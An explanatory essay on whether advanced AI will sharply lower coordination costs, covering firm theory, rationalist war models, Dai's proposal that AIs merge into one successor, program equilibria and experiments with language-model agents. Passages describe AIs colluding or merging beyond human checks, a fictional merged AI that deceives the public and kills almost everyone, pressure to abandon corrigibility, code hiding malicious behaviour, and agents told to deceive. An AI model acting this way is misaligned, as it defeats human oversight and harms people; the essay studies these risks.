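# Will advanced AI sharply lower the cost of coordination?

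## The question and the costs it concerns

Coordination cost is everything that parties spend or lose in trying to act together. It includes the effort companies put into haggling over a contract or auditing a supplier, the ten years governments may take to negotiate a treaty, and the benefits lost when a deal that would have left both sides better off never happens. Some people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence think that advanced AI systems will have far lower coordination costs than humans do. If they are right, much of what economists know about firms, markets and war may not apply to these systems, because most of it assumes that the parties are human.

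Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, put this question to economists in a 2021 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Problems in AI risk that economists could potentially contribute to*. Dai had already drawn up a list for philosophers in 2019, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, with an entry on how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. Dai set out the reasoning behind the coordination question in July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman machine intelligence, and returned to it in two short posts in 2019. In one of them, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued, without giving data, that AIs would probably coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans can, and asked readers whether they agreed.

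### What the costs consist of

A café owner who needs pastries every morning has to find a bakery that can deliver at six (search) and agree on a price with it (bargaining). The bakery knows the lowest price it would accept. Economists call this private information, meaning something one party knows and has a reason to hide or misstate. Because of it, the café ordinarily pays more than it would have to, and occasionally both sides hold out for too much and lose a deal that would have benefited them both. If the pastries arrive late or stale, the owner needs a remedy, such as withholding payment or suing (enforcement). Transaction costs are the part of coordination costs that arises in trade between separate parties, like the café and the bakery.

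Suppose the owner hires a baker instead. The haggling mostly stops, but the baker now uses the owner's butter and paid hours, and may be careless with them when nobody else is in the kitchen. Agency cost is the loss that comes from having someone with different aims act on one's behalf, including what is spent on watching them or paying them to comply. Drawing on the academic literature, the economist Robin Hanson writes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency gets harder when agents can hide what they know and do, when results are a noisy sign of effort, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another.

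The remaining cost is communication. Somebody has to tell the baker that Saturday's order is for a wedding, whether the baker is an employee or an outside supplier.

Two people who wanted exactly the same thing would have no reason to haggle, bluff or check up on each other, but they would still face the costs of search and communication, because they would have to find each other and pass on what they know. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the other post of 2019, Dai lists the costs of differing values that a company staffed by like-minded AIs would escape: monitoring and auditing, expensive gestures to prove good faith, and the "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer so little that honest sellers leave. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do more or less any mental work a person can. A technology that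 only removed conflicts of aims would leave the costs of search and communication in place.

### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

The British economist Ronald Coase used the difference between the café's two options to explain why companies exist. Textbooks of his day described prices as directing who makes what, yet inside a company workers change departments because a manager tells them to, with no price involved. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Coase asked why anyone would organize work this way if markets work so well. His answer was that using the market has costs. The café owner who buys pastries has to find out the going price and negotiate each purchase. An employment contract replaces those negotiations with a single one, in which the baker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

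The café does not also roast its own coffee and wash its own aprons because each further task takes some of the owner's attention, and an owner overseeing a dozen tasks makes mistakes that a specialist would not. Suppose dealing with an outside bakery costs 20 a day in time and mishaps, and overseeing a baker costs 12. The owner hires the baker. Dealing with an outside laundry costs 5 a day, and running one in the back room on top of the other work would cost 15, so the owner sends the aprons out. In Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the market.

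Coase also saw that most inventions change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. The telephone made it easier to run a distant branch, but also to ring round for quotes. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls more, so even if AI makes coordination cheap, organisations may not get bigger.

### Trade or merge

*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) applies much the same comparison to two whole companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, some of those costs disappear, but agency costs rise because the combined company has to keep more people, all with their own aims, in line for as long as it exists.

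Dai suggested that two AIs would face the same choice but might find merging much more attractive. In a merger, two or more AIs would hand their resources to one AI, built or modified to pursue an agreed combination of their goals. Dai describes those goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can be described as seeking the highest expected number. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of the original functions. The original AIs would have to check, while building it, that it really will do so. After that, they would have no managers to audit or staff to motivate.

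Suppose trading costs *t* a year, and merging costs *m* at the start plus *a* each year. Over *n* years, merging is cheaper if *m* + *an* < *tn*. If *a* is less than *t*, this happens after *m*/(*t* − *a*) years; otherwise, merging is never cheaper. Two human companies with *t* = 10, *m* = 30 and *a* = 12 should therefore stay separate permanently. Dai claims, in effect, that *a* drops to roughly zero for AIs. With *t* and *m* unchanged, merging then becomes cheaper after three years. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AIs might end up merging voluntarily into one.

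The argument has two weaknesses. First, Dai assumed that AIs that trade would face the same transaction costs as before. But AIs might also have lower costs for bargaining and enforcing contracts, which would weaken the case for merging while strengthening the case that AI lowers coordination costs. Coase raised the same issue with the telephone. Second, the size of *m* is uncertain. Dai thought it much easier to verify an AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running. That seems right, but the easier task may still be hard. Developers today train their systems rather than write them line by line, and nobody can yet confidently determine a trained system's goals by inspecting it.

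### Why rational rivals fight

Companies that cannot agree usually walk away, but states sometimes go to war. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they ever do. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would do better to agree beforehand on a division close to the one a war would produce on average.

Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70. More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the shares for A that both sides would accept run from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, a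 range as wide as the two costs combined. As long as war is costly and neither side enjoys gambling, there is a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

Either side may have private information. Suppose A might be stronger than it looks, with a 0.8 chance of winning, which would raise the value of war to A from 50 to 70. A knows whether it is strong, but B does not. If B offers 70, A will accept either way and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A refuses and B gets a war worth 20 − 10 = 10. If B puts the chance of a strong A at one in four, offering 50 is worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40 on average, which is better than a certain 30. B therefore rationally makes the low offer, and one time in four there is a war. A strong A cannot convince B by announcing its strength, because an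 ordinary A would make the same announcement to get the extra 20.

War can also break out when both sides know everything, if they have a commitment problem, meaning that a deal would benefit both but one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it. Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of winning today but will have a 0.8 chance in a few years. Fighting now is worth 60 to B and 20 to A, so both would prefer a permanent split of 65 to B and 35 to A. But once A is stronger, war will be worth 70 to A, and A will insist on at least that much. B can foresee this, so it attacks now unless the peaceful years in between are worth a lot. Coalitions face the same problem. The economist James Miller, in *The Interpretability Paradox in AGI Development*, reports a discussion with Hanson about a world of many competing AIs, in which a group might unite to seize what the others own. Its members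 would need some assurance that they would not turn on each other after winning, as the French revolutionaries did.

Finally, some stakes cannot be divided. Two claimants to a throne, for example, cannot split it 60/40. Fearon found this explanation the least convincing, since rivals can pay compensation or take turns. They could also draw lots, with the odds matched to their strength, but getting the loser to accept the result is a commitment problem too.

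AIs that could show each other their real strength would have less to bluff about. If they could also bind themselves to an agreement, for instance by running code that the other side can read, they would lose fewer deals to mistrust. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee either ability. In the first example, B reasons perfectly well and still ends up at war one time in four.

### One power or several

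In a unipolar outcome, one power, often called a singleton, makes the decisive choices. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers do. Neither is guaranteed to be safe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine is the cause. LessWrong's *Economic Consequences of AGI* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that competition among digital minds living at subsistence level would eliminate culture, and that only a singleton could prevent this.

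The cost of coordination matters for AI risk because rivalry among AIs protects people only as long as the rivals find it hard to combine. Hanson had hoped that robots would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, however, Hanson calls it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into a single system and so defeat the checks and balances of competition.

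### Three mechanisms and three questions

Coordination costs might fall in three ways. First, AIs with different goals might merge, perhaps as part of a value handshake, a settlement in which they avoid conflict by merging or dividing resources according to their bargaining strength. Second, they might stay separate and make binding agreements, which the parties either cannot break or cannot profit from breaking. Third, copies of one AI might replace the many people in a firm, leaving few conflicting aims within it. Dai noted that the copies would not need explicit utility functions, which merging in the 2008 sense requires.

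People debating AI's effect on coordination costs tend to conflate three questions: whether the costs will fall at all, how far and how suddenly they will fall, and for whom.

Coordination costs may not fall at all. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, draws on Hammond and colleagues' (2025) classification of how groups of AIs can go wrong: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that have no time to communicate may miscoordinate, and agents with opposed interests may turn to coercion and extortion. Collusion differs from these two failures because the agents coordinate well, but in a way that harms others.

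The size of the fall matters because a modest one would lead to somewhat larger companies and fewer failed negotiations, whereas Dai's argument for merging requires one particular cost, agency, to fall close to zero. When a reader asked the economist Anton Korinek about Dai's post on economies of scale in December 2021, he called it a pretty plausible scenario but not the only one. Speed also matters, because courts and competition authorities would have time to adapt if costs fell over decades, but if one group of AIs learns to act as a unit years before anyone else does, its rivals may not get the chance to catch up.

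AIs that coordinate easily with each other could be harder for humans to supervise, because, according to Hanson, easy coordination among agents is one of the things that make agency harder. Dai saw a further difficulty with corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets a person shut it down or change how it works. Such a system could hardly merge with one that doesn't allow this, so the AIs that people still control might be left out of the agreement.

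## Merging: two AIs become one with combined goals

In the kind of merger Dai describes, two AIs would agree on a combined goal and build a successor to pursue it, in a place where both could inspect the work. They would gradually transfer their computers, factories and money to the successor, then shut down. No AIs have done this, so the case for it rests on reasoning about what such AIs could do and on some mathematics about combining goals.

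### Building the successor and handing over

An existing AI can show a rival some code and claim to run only that code, but the rival cannot easily verify this. If the two build a new AI together, each can watch the machines being assembled and the program being loaded, so Dai thought the new AI would be much easier to check. However, both sides would learn only which program the new AI runs, and they would have to establish its goals in some other way.

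The transfer is risky too, since a side that hands over everything first is at the other's mercy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, suggests how two sides might manage it. In the story, America and China end an arms race by replacing their leading AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, although the public believes it will serve both nations. The following year it kills almost everyone.

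The replacement happens in stages, which is meant to remove the need for trust. If one side backs out when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything the other side has. Either side could hide a data centre full of old AIs, but once the new AI runs most of that side's machines, it will hunt for the hidden AIs. This seems a good deterrent late in the process, but at 2% a side loses very little by backing out. AI 2027 also treats designing a compromise AI as impossible today and easy only once researchers can give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose.

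In *AI 2027 Response*, a reply on LessWrong, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs in the story could merge. The American AI is well ahead of the Chinese one, which may be unable to tell whether the American AI is cheating in the design of their successor. The Chinese AI would want a bigger share to make up for that risk, possibly bigger than the American AI would concede. Joint inspection therefore seems most useful between AIs of nearly equal ability.

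### Dividing 100 units

Suppose AIs A and B both claim 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and leave 80 to the winner, and A would win with probability 0.6. On average, A would get 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from a war and B would get 0.4 × 80 = 32. In the simplest form of a value handshake, they split the resources 60/40 instead, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40 because none are destroyed.

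They could do this by drawing a border and staying separate. A merger can do better if some resources suit one goal more than the other. Say half the units are mines and half are farmland. A gets 1.5 from each unit of mine and 0.5 from each unit of farmland, and B gets the reverse. If each takes half the mines and half the farmland, each gets 50. A merged AI could use all the mines for A's goal and all the farmland for B's, which gives each of them 75. Separate AIs could reach the same result by trading, but they would incur transaction costs.

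B may reject a merger if the successor's utility function weights each AI's utility by its chance of winning a war. A's chance is 0.6, so the successor would maximize 0.6 times A's utility plus 0.4 times B's. In the earlier example of 100 identical units, suppose both utilities are linear, meaning that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. If A's goal gets *x* units, the successor scores 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*. This is highest at *x* = 100, so A gets everything. B would never agree to this, because it could have expected 32 from a war.

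If both utilities are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, the successor maximises 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(100 − *x*). This peaks where 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(100 − *x*), at *x* = 60, so the same weights now produce the 60/40 split.

The weights in a combined utility function are therefore not shares of the resources. With linear utilities and equal weights, every split scores 50, so the successor is indifferent between them. If serving B took even slightly fewer resources, B would get everything.

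AIs with linear utilities could use a lottery instead. The successor would pursue only A's goal with probability 0.6 and only B's with probability 0.4. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war. The draw has to happen once neither side can back out, because the loser gets nothing.

Gatlen proposes that the two AIs in the scenario hold a lottery instead of combining their values. In Gatlen's illustration, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of the American AI winning, and a 10% chance of the Chinese AI winning. If they drew lots at 80/20 odds and deleted the loser, each would double its chance of survival. Gatlen concedes that no stronger party exists to make the loser go through with it.

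The possible gains from merging also depend on how much room there is for compromise. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and assumes that agents prefer the outcomes they consider more probable. The paper proves that combining agents can never benefit all of them when only two outcomes are possible, but sometimes can when there are three or more. The model differs greatly from a contest over territory and leaves out the savings from avoiding a war, but it fits the intuition that two parties have little to trade when the only issue between them is a yes-or-no question.

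### When the AIs disagree about facts

The idea of adding up weighted utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem shows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes that all members assign the same probabilities to events.

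*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proved that such a machine must judge each player's interests by that player's beliefs. It must also change how much weight it gives each player's interests as it learns, multiplying each player's weight by the probability that player had given to what the machine then observed.

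Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gave an event a probability of 0.8 while B gave it 0.4. If the event happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which scale up to 2/3 and 1/3. If it doesn't happen, they become 0.1 and 0.3, which scale up to 1/4 and 3/4. After ten observations that A thought twice as likely as B did, A's weight is 1,024 times B's.

The players accept this because it works like a bet that each expects to win. In Critch's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the guaranteed 20 from an even split. They can't both be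 right, and if Alice's forecast is accurate, Bob gets only 3 on average.

This counts against the method in Dai's 2008 message, which combined the two AIs' probabilities and, separately, their utilities. With equal weights, a robot built that way would cut the cake in half whatever colour it saw, and both Alice and Bob would think a better deal had been possible.

How much this matters depends on how much advanced AIs would still disagree after sharing their evidence. If they have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's formula holds. Critch assumes that the players disagree even though they know each other's beliefs, but concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't.

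Dai replied that AIs able to merge would adopt decision procedures that their merged successor would also use. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed earlier, might qualify, but had not spent much time on the question. An updateless agent decides at the start what it will do after each possible observation. Two such agents could choose a joint plan using a weighted sum of how much each values the whole plan, and their successor would follow it without revising the weights. But if the plan is Pareto optimal by the original agents' beliefs, Critch's theorem still applies to the successor's actions, so they still favor the better forecaster.

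### Whether AIs would have goals they can combine

All of this assumes that each AI has a utility function to contribute. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, and any goals they have may be too entangled with the rest of the network to separate out. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that the American AI in the scenario would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately.

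There is some evidence that AI models' preferences are becoming more orderly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices language models say they would make across many situations fit a single consistent utility function better as the models become more capable. This makes the weighted sum a more plausible description of what two AIs might agree on. But the paper inferred the function from the models' answers, so it describes their choices and isn't a component that engineers can extract from one model and add to another.

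Dai offered two replies to the objection. First, AIs with separable goals can merge, so they will outcompete other AIs if they are nearly as intelligent. Second, even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. Dai's closest human comparison was two people having and raising a child together. The second reply suits today's systems better, since they have no separable goals. But a negotiated compromise is less precise than a weighted sum, so each side would be less sure of what it is getting.

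Dai suggested that minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, which "should work just as well as merging". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It sets out a formal test of when several agents count as one, and applies it to two agents that share a utility function and each choose 0 or 1. Suppose they score 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 twice. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the pair fails the test. They could avoid this by communicating, but then sharing a goal hasn't removed the need to communicate.

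Another objection is that the ability to merge will probably grow gradually. Today's AIs can't merge, and if later ones improve step by step, people will see power concentrating and can intervene. AIs might be only slightly better than humans at coordinating when they first take over important decisions. But gradual growth can still end in a single agent, and seeing the trend won't protect people if every company gains by going one step further.

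### Bargaining over the weights

Merging AIs also have to bargain over the terms. In the 100-unit example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units to a war. They could choose the 60/40 split, or they could share the 20 units saved equally, which gives A 58 and B 42.

The rule for dividing the savings affects how the AIs behave before they merge. Suppose they split the savings equally, and B builds a weapon that would make a war destroy 40 units instead of 20. War is now worth 36 to A and 24 to B, so splitting the 40 units saved gives them 56 and 44. The weapon has gained B 2 units, even though B is no more likely to win a war.

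An AI might also lie about what it wants, or rewrite itself to want it more strongly, to get a better deal. Dai suggested that the two sides could look at records of how each AI was trained. That may not be enough, because if one AI is capable enough to study the other's past, the other can probably disguise it. Dai still considers enforcement the bigger obstacle for humans, and expects that solving it would greatly reduce coordination costs even if bargaining stayed hard.

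### One power, or two that cannot trust each other

Dai thought that AIs might keep merging until only a singleton was left, because this would get them the most out of cooperating. But Dai also noticed that AIs that merge by rewriting themselves may need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone has done it, and there is no third party once only two blocs remain. Merging could stop at that point. Joint construction might solve this problem, because each side does its own inspecting, but only if the staged handover works between two rivals with nobody to appeal to.

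Hanson's hopes for humanity depend on there being several powers. *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly about whether the locals respect their property. Hanson argues that if people and robots shared the same law, people could live comfortably on their savings whatever the robots valued.

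*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that if AIs can merge, and so need no law among themselves, working to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile. Hanson's hope is shaky even without a merger, because rules that AIs negotiate among themselves may not protect humans. The rules that European powers negotiated in the 1880s for dividing up Africa did little for Africans.

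Dai also worried that corrigible AIs would be poor partners in a merger, since their owners could undo the deal. If merging brings a large advantage, these AIs will fall behind, and developers will be tempted to stop making AIs corrigible. Dai has also argued that easy merging would push other agents, including humans, to simplify their goals to join a winning coalition before they understand what they really want. In November 2025, Dai still included the 2019 post in a list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

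The difficulty is smaller if both AIs answer to human owners who can negotiate with each other. Dai's objection applies to AIs that are not correctable "in the same way", so it does not rule out a successor that both sets of owners can correct together. The owners would have to settle who may order a shutdown and what happens when they disagree.

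## Binding agreements between separate AIs

Two AIs that cannot merge, or whose owners won't allow it, could make a deal instead. In the comments on the 2019 post on low-cost coordination, a reader suggested that rivals who agree on who would win a war have no reason to fight it. Dai replied with an example in which country A would beat country B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with B surrendering on any number except ten, and save $2 trillion between them.

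But nothing forces A to honor the result if the roll is a ten. If A loses the roll and attacks anyway, it still has a 90% chance of winning, so B's overall risk of conquest rises from 90% to 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). Attacking is worthwhile for A if it values B's territory at more than about $1.1 trillion. B can foresee this and could refuse the roll and fight at once. That would cost B an extra $0.9 trillion on average but raise its chance of survival from 1% to 10%, so B prefers war if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion. Paying B to surrender doesn't help either, because A could take the money back after the conquest. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and AIs might have ways around it that countries lack.

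### Programs that read each other

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term in 2004, used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program then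 defects.

Programs that cooperate only when their code is identical are fragile, because a single extra space in one of them makes both defect. The code of AIs from two different companies would never match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a program called FairBot that responds to what the opponent will do instead of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

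When FairBot meets FairBot, each program's choice depends on the other's, and both cooperating seems as consistent as both defecting. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which outcome occurs. According to the theorem, if a system can prove that "if S has a proof, then S is true" for any statement S, it can also prove S itself. This condition is stricter than it sounds, because a consistent system can meet it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

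Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can verify this implication by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. They avoid mutual defection because each cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation and defects only if its search fails. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

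Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. An AI that cooperated with everyone would therefore do badly among such programs.

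Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough; otherwise both defect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold among the field's open problems, so it is still unknown how much computation this kind of cooperation requires.

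*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that can cooperate without proving anything about its opponent. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 5%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When two copies meet, each simulation can start another one inside it, but every level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on, so both players get 3. A program that always defects gets 5 when its opponent cooperates unconditionally and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. Lowering the probability to 1% would cut this average to 1.04 but lengthen the average chain to 100 levels.

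In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, so the designers of two AIs would not have to agree on one method beforehand.

Agreements among more than two parties are harder. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that a program with two opponents has to simulate both. If each program has a 0.05 probability of skipping simulation, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs almost doubles at each level and the process may never end. The paper solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. A treaty among many AIs would then need a source of randomness that all of them trust.

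### Whether AIs can read one another

These results assume that a program's text reveals what it will do. The text of a modern AI consists mostly of billions of numbers adjusted during training. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post, likens expecting AIs to coordinate by reading each other's code to expecting humans to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. FairBot would probably fail here because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

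Simulating an AI requires a copy of its network but not an understanding of how the network works. Few AIs or owners would want to give a rival that copy, because the rival could search it for weaknesses or use it for its own work. The method also fails if the simulated AI can tell it is in a simulation, since it could cooperate there and defect in reality.

Code may hide malicious behavior even when experts can read it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write harmless-looking programs that secretly misbehave. The 2015 task was to write software for inspecting warheads under a disarmament treaty. The winning program altered how much data the inspection compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

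Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. According to Levine, even the engineers who design today's AIs often can't follow a model's thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, and newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A treaty inspector would have an even harder task, because the network would come from a rival with a motive to mislead.

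An AI might also show one program and run another. Secure hardware could help detect this, because some processors can produce a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key built into the chip. The other side could then confirm that a particular network is running on that chip, provided it trusts the manufacturer and can rule out tampering. It would still not know how the network will behave or what is running on other machines.

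Cheating might be easier for AIs than for humans. One reader of Dai's post pointed out that humans have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a government, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and disappear. This seems more worrying for small AI agents than for major powers, whose factories and data centres are harder to hide.

AIs that can't read each other could still hand the relevant decision to a simpler program that both can read, such as twenty lines of code that control a payment. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose the deposits if they break the treaty. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma deposit 2.5 each and forfeit it by defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the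 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields −1.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Both players should now cooperate whatever they expect of each other, and whoever holds the deposits only has to see what they did.

This would work well for trade but less well for the two countries in Dai's example. A's deposit would have to exceed its expected gain from attacking B, and if A were strong enough to conquer B, it might also be able to seize the deposit. Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. These bots would have a narrower job than the jointly built successor in a merger, but either side could try to sabotage them in the same way.

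### Deciding who gets what

Enforcement doesn't determine which agreement the parties make. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, B could always cooperate while A cooperates only half the time. A would average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, and B would average 1.5, which is more than the 1 it could guarantee itself.

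A could submit a program that offers exactly these terms and otherwise defects. If B sees this program before choosing its own, its best reply is to accept. But the technology that makes promises binding also makes threats binding, so B could submit a program that demands 4 for itself. If both submit their programs without waiting for the other, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race in a 2019 post, "The Commitment Races problem". Each side gains by committing to a harsh demand before the other does, so both are tempted to commit before they have thought it through.

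Greater intelligence may not solve this. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which builds on Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda on conflict between advanced AIs, argues that two very capable systems could still have incompatible ideas of a fair deal. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, splitting the resources by strength gave A 60, and sharing the savings equally gave B 42. If A has bound itself to refuse less than 60 and B to refuse less than 42, their demands exceed the total by 2 units, and the resulting war destroys 20.

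Either side may have good reason to hold out, because a reputation for rejecting unfair offers protects an agent from exploitation. Torges suggests that AIs could learn to reject such offers through training or by imitating people. Negotiating over which standard of fairness to use would raise the same problem, because each standard favours one side. Torges thinks that today's developers are better placed to agree on compatible systems, because they don't yet know who would gain from which standard. Developers may also train their AIs so similarly that the systems end up with the same standards, though nothing guarantees this.

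Dai's view that enforcement is the larger obstacle rests on examples from human institutions. In large companies, employees shirk and managers build empires because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics chase publications because universities can reward those more easily than work on the most important problems. Better bargaining would fix neither problem. The reader who had raised the bargaining problem gave other examples, including two children fighting over a toy and a couple arguing about the dishes.

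Dai is probably right about most of the costs people bear today. But bosses and courts limit the damage when people in a company or a marriage fail to agree, while rival powers have no authority above them. If AI solved the problem of enforcing agreements, incompatible demands could become a leading cause of the remaining wars.

There may be ways to make such failures less harmful. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on changes to a game that leave none of the parties worse off, however their agents play. For example, two owners might tell their AIs to bargain as before, but to settle any war by a simulation with a binding result. The AIs could still fail to agree, but the failure would destroy nothing. This again depends on enforcement, so progress on Dai's problem could also help with bargaining.

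### Tests with language models

Language models can now read and write programs, so researchers can test some of these ideas. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

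That level of accuracy might be enough for low-stakes deals. If a defector fooled its opponent 12% of the time, it would earn 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 on average, well short of the 3 it could get by cooperating. But the strategies came from a public library and were not written to fool anyone. A 12% error rate would also be far too high if a country could lose its independence because of a mistake.

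In a second experiment, agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of the game. The agents could then study their opponent's code and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

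The honest agents lost a few points to the other two types. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code meant to mislead, but did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-honest and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers took over the population.

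The results provide little evidence about whether readable code makes agreements binding. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This strategy can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if neither side can see the other's code. Dai's example is closer to a one-shot game, since B doesn't get another round after A conquers it.

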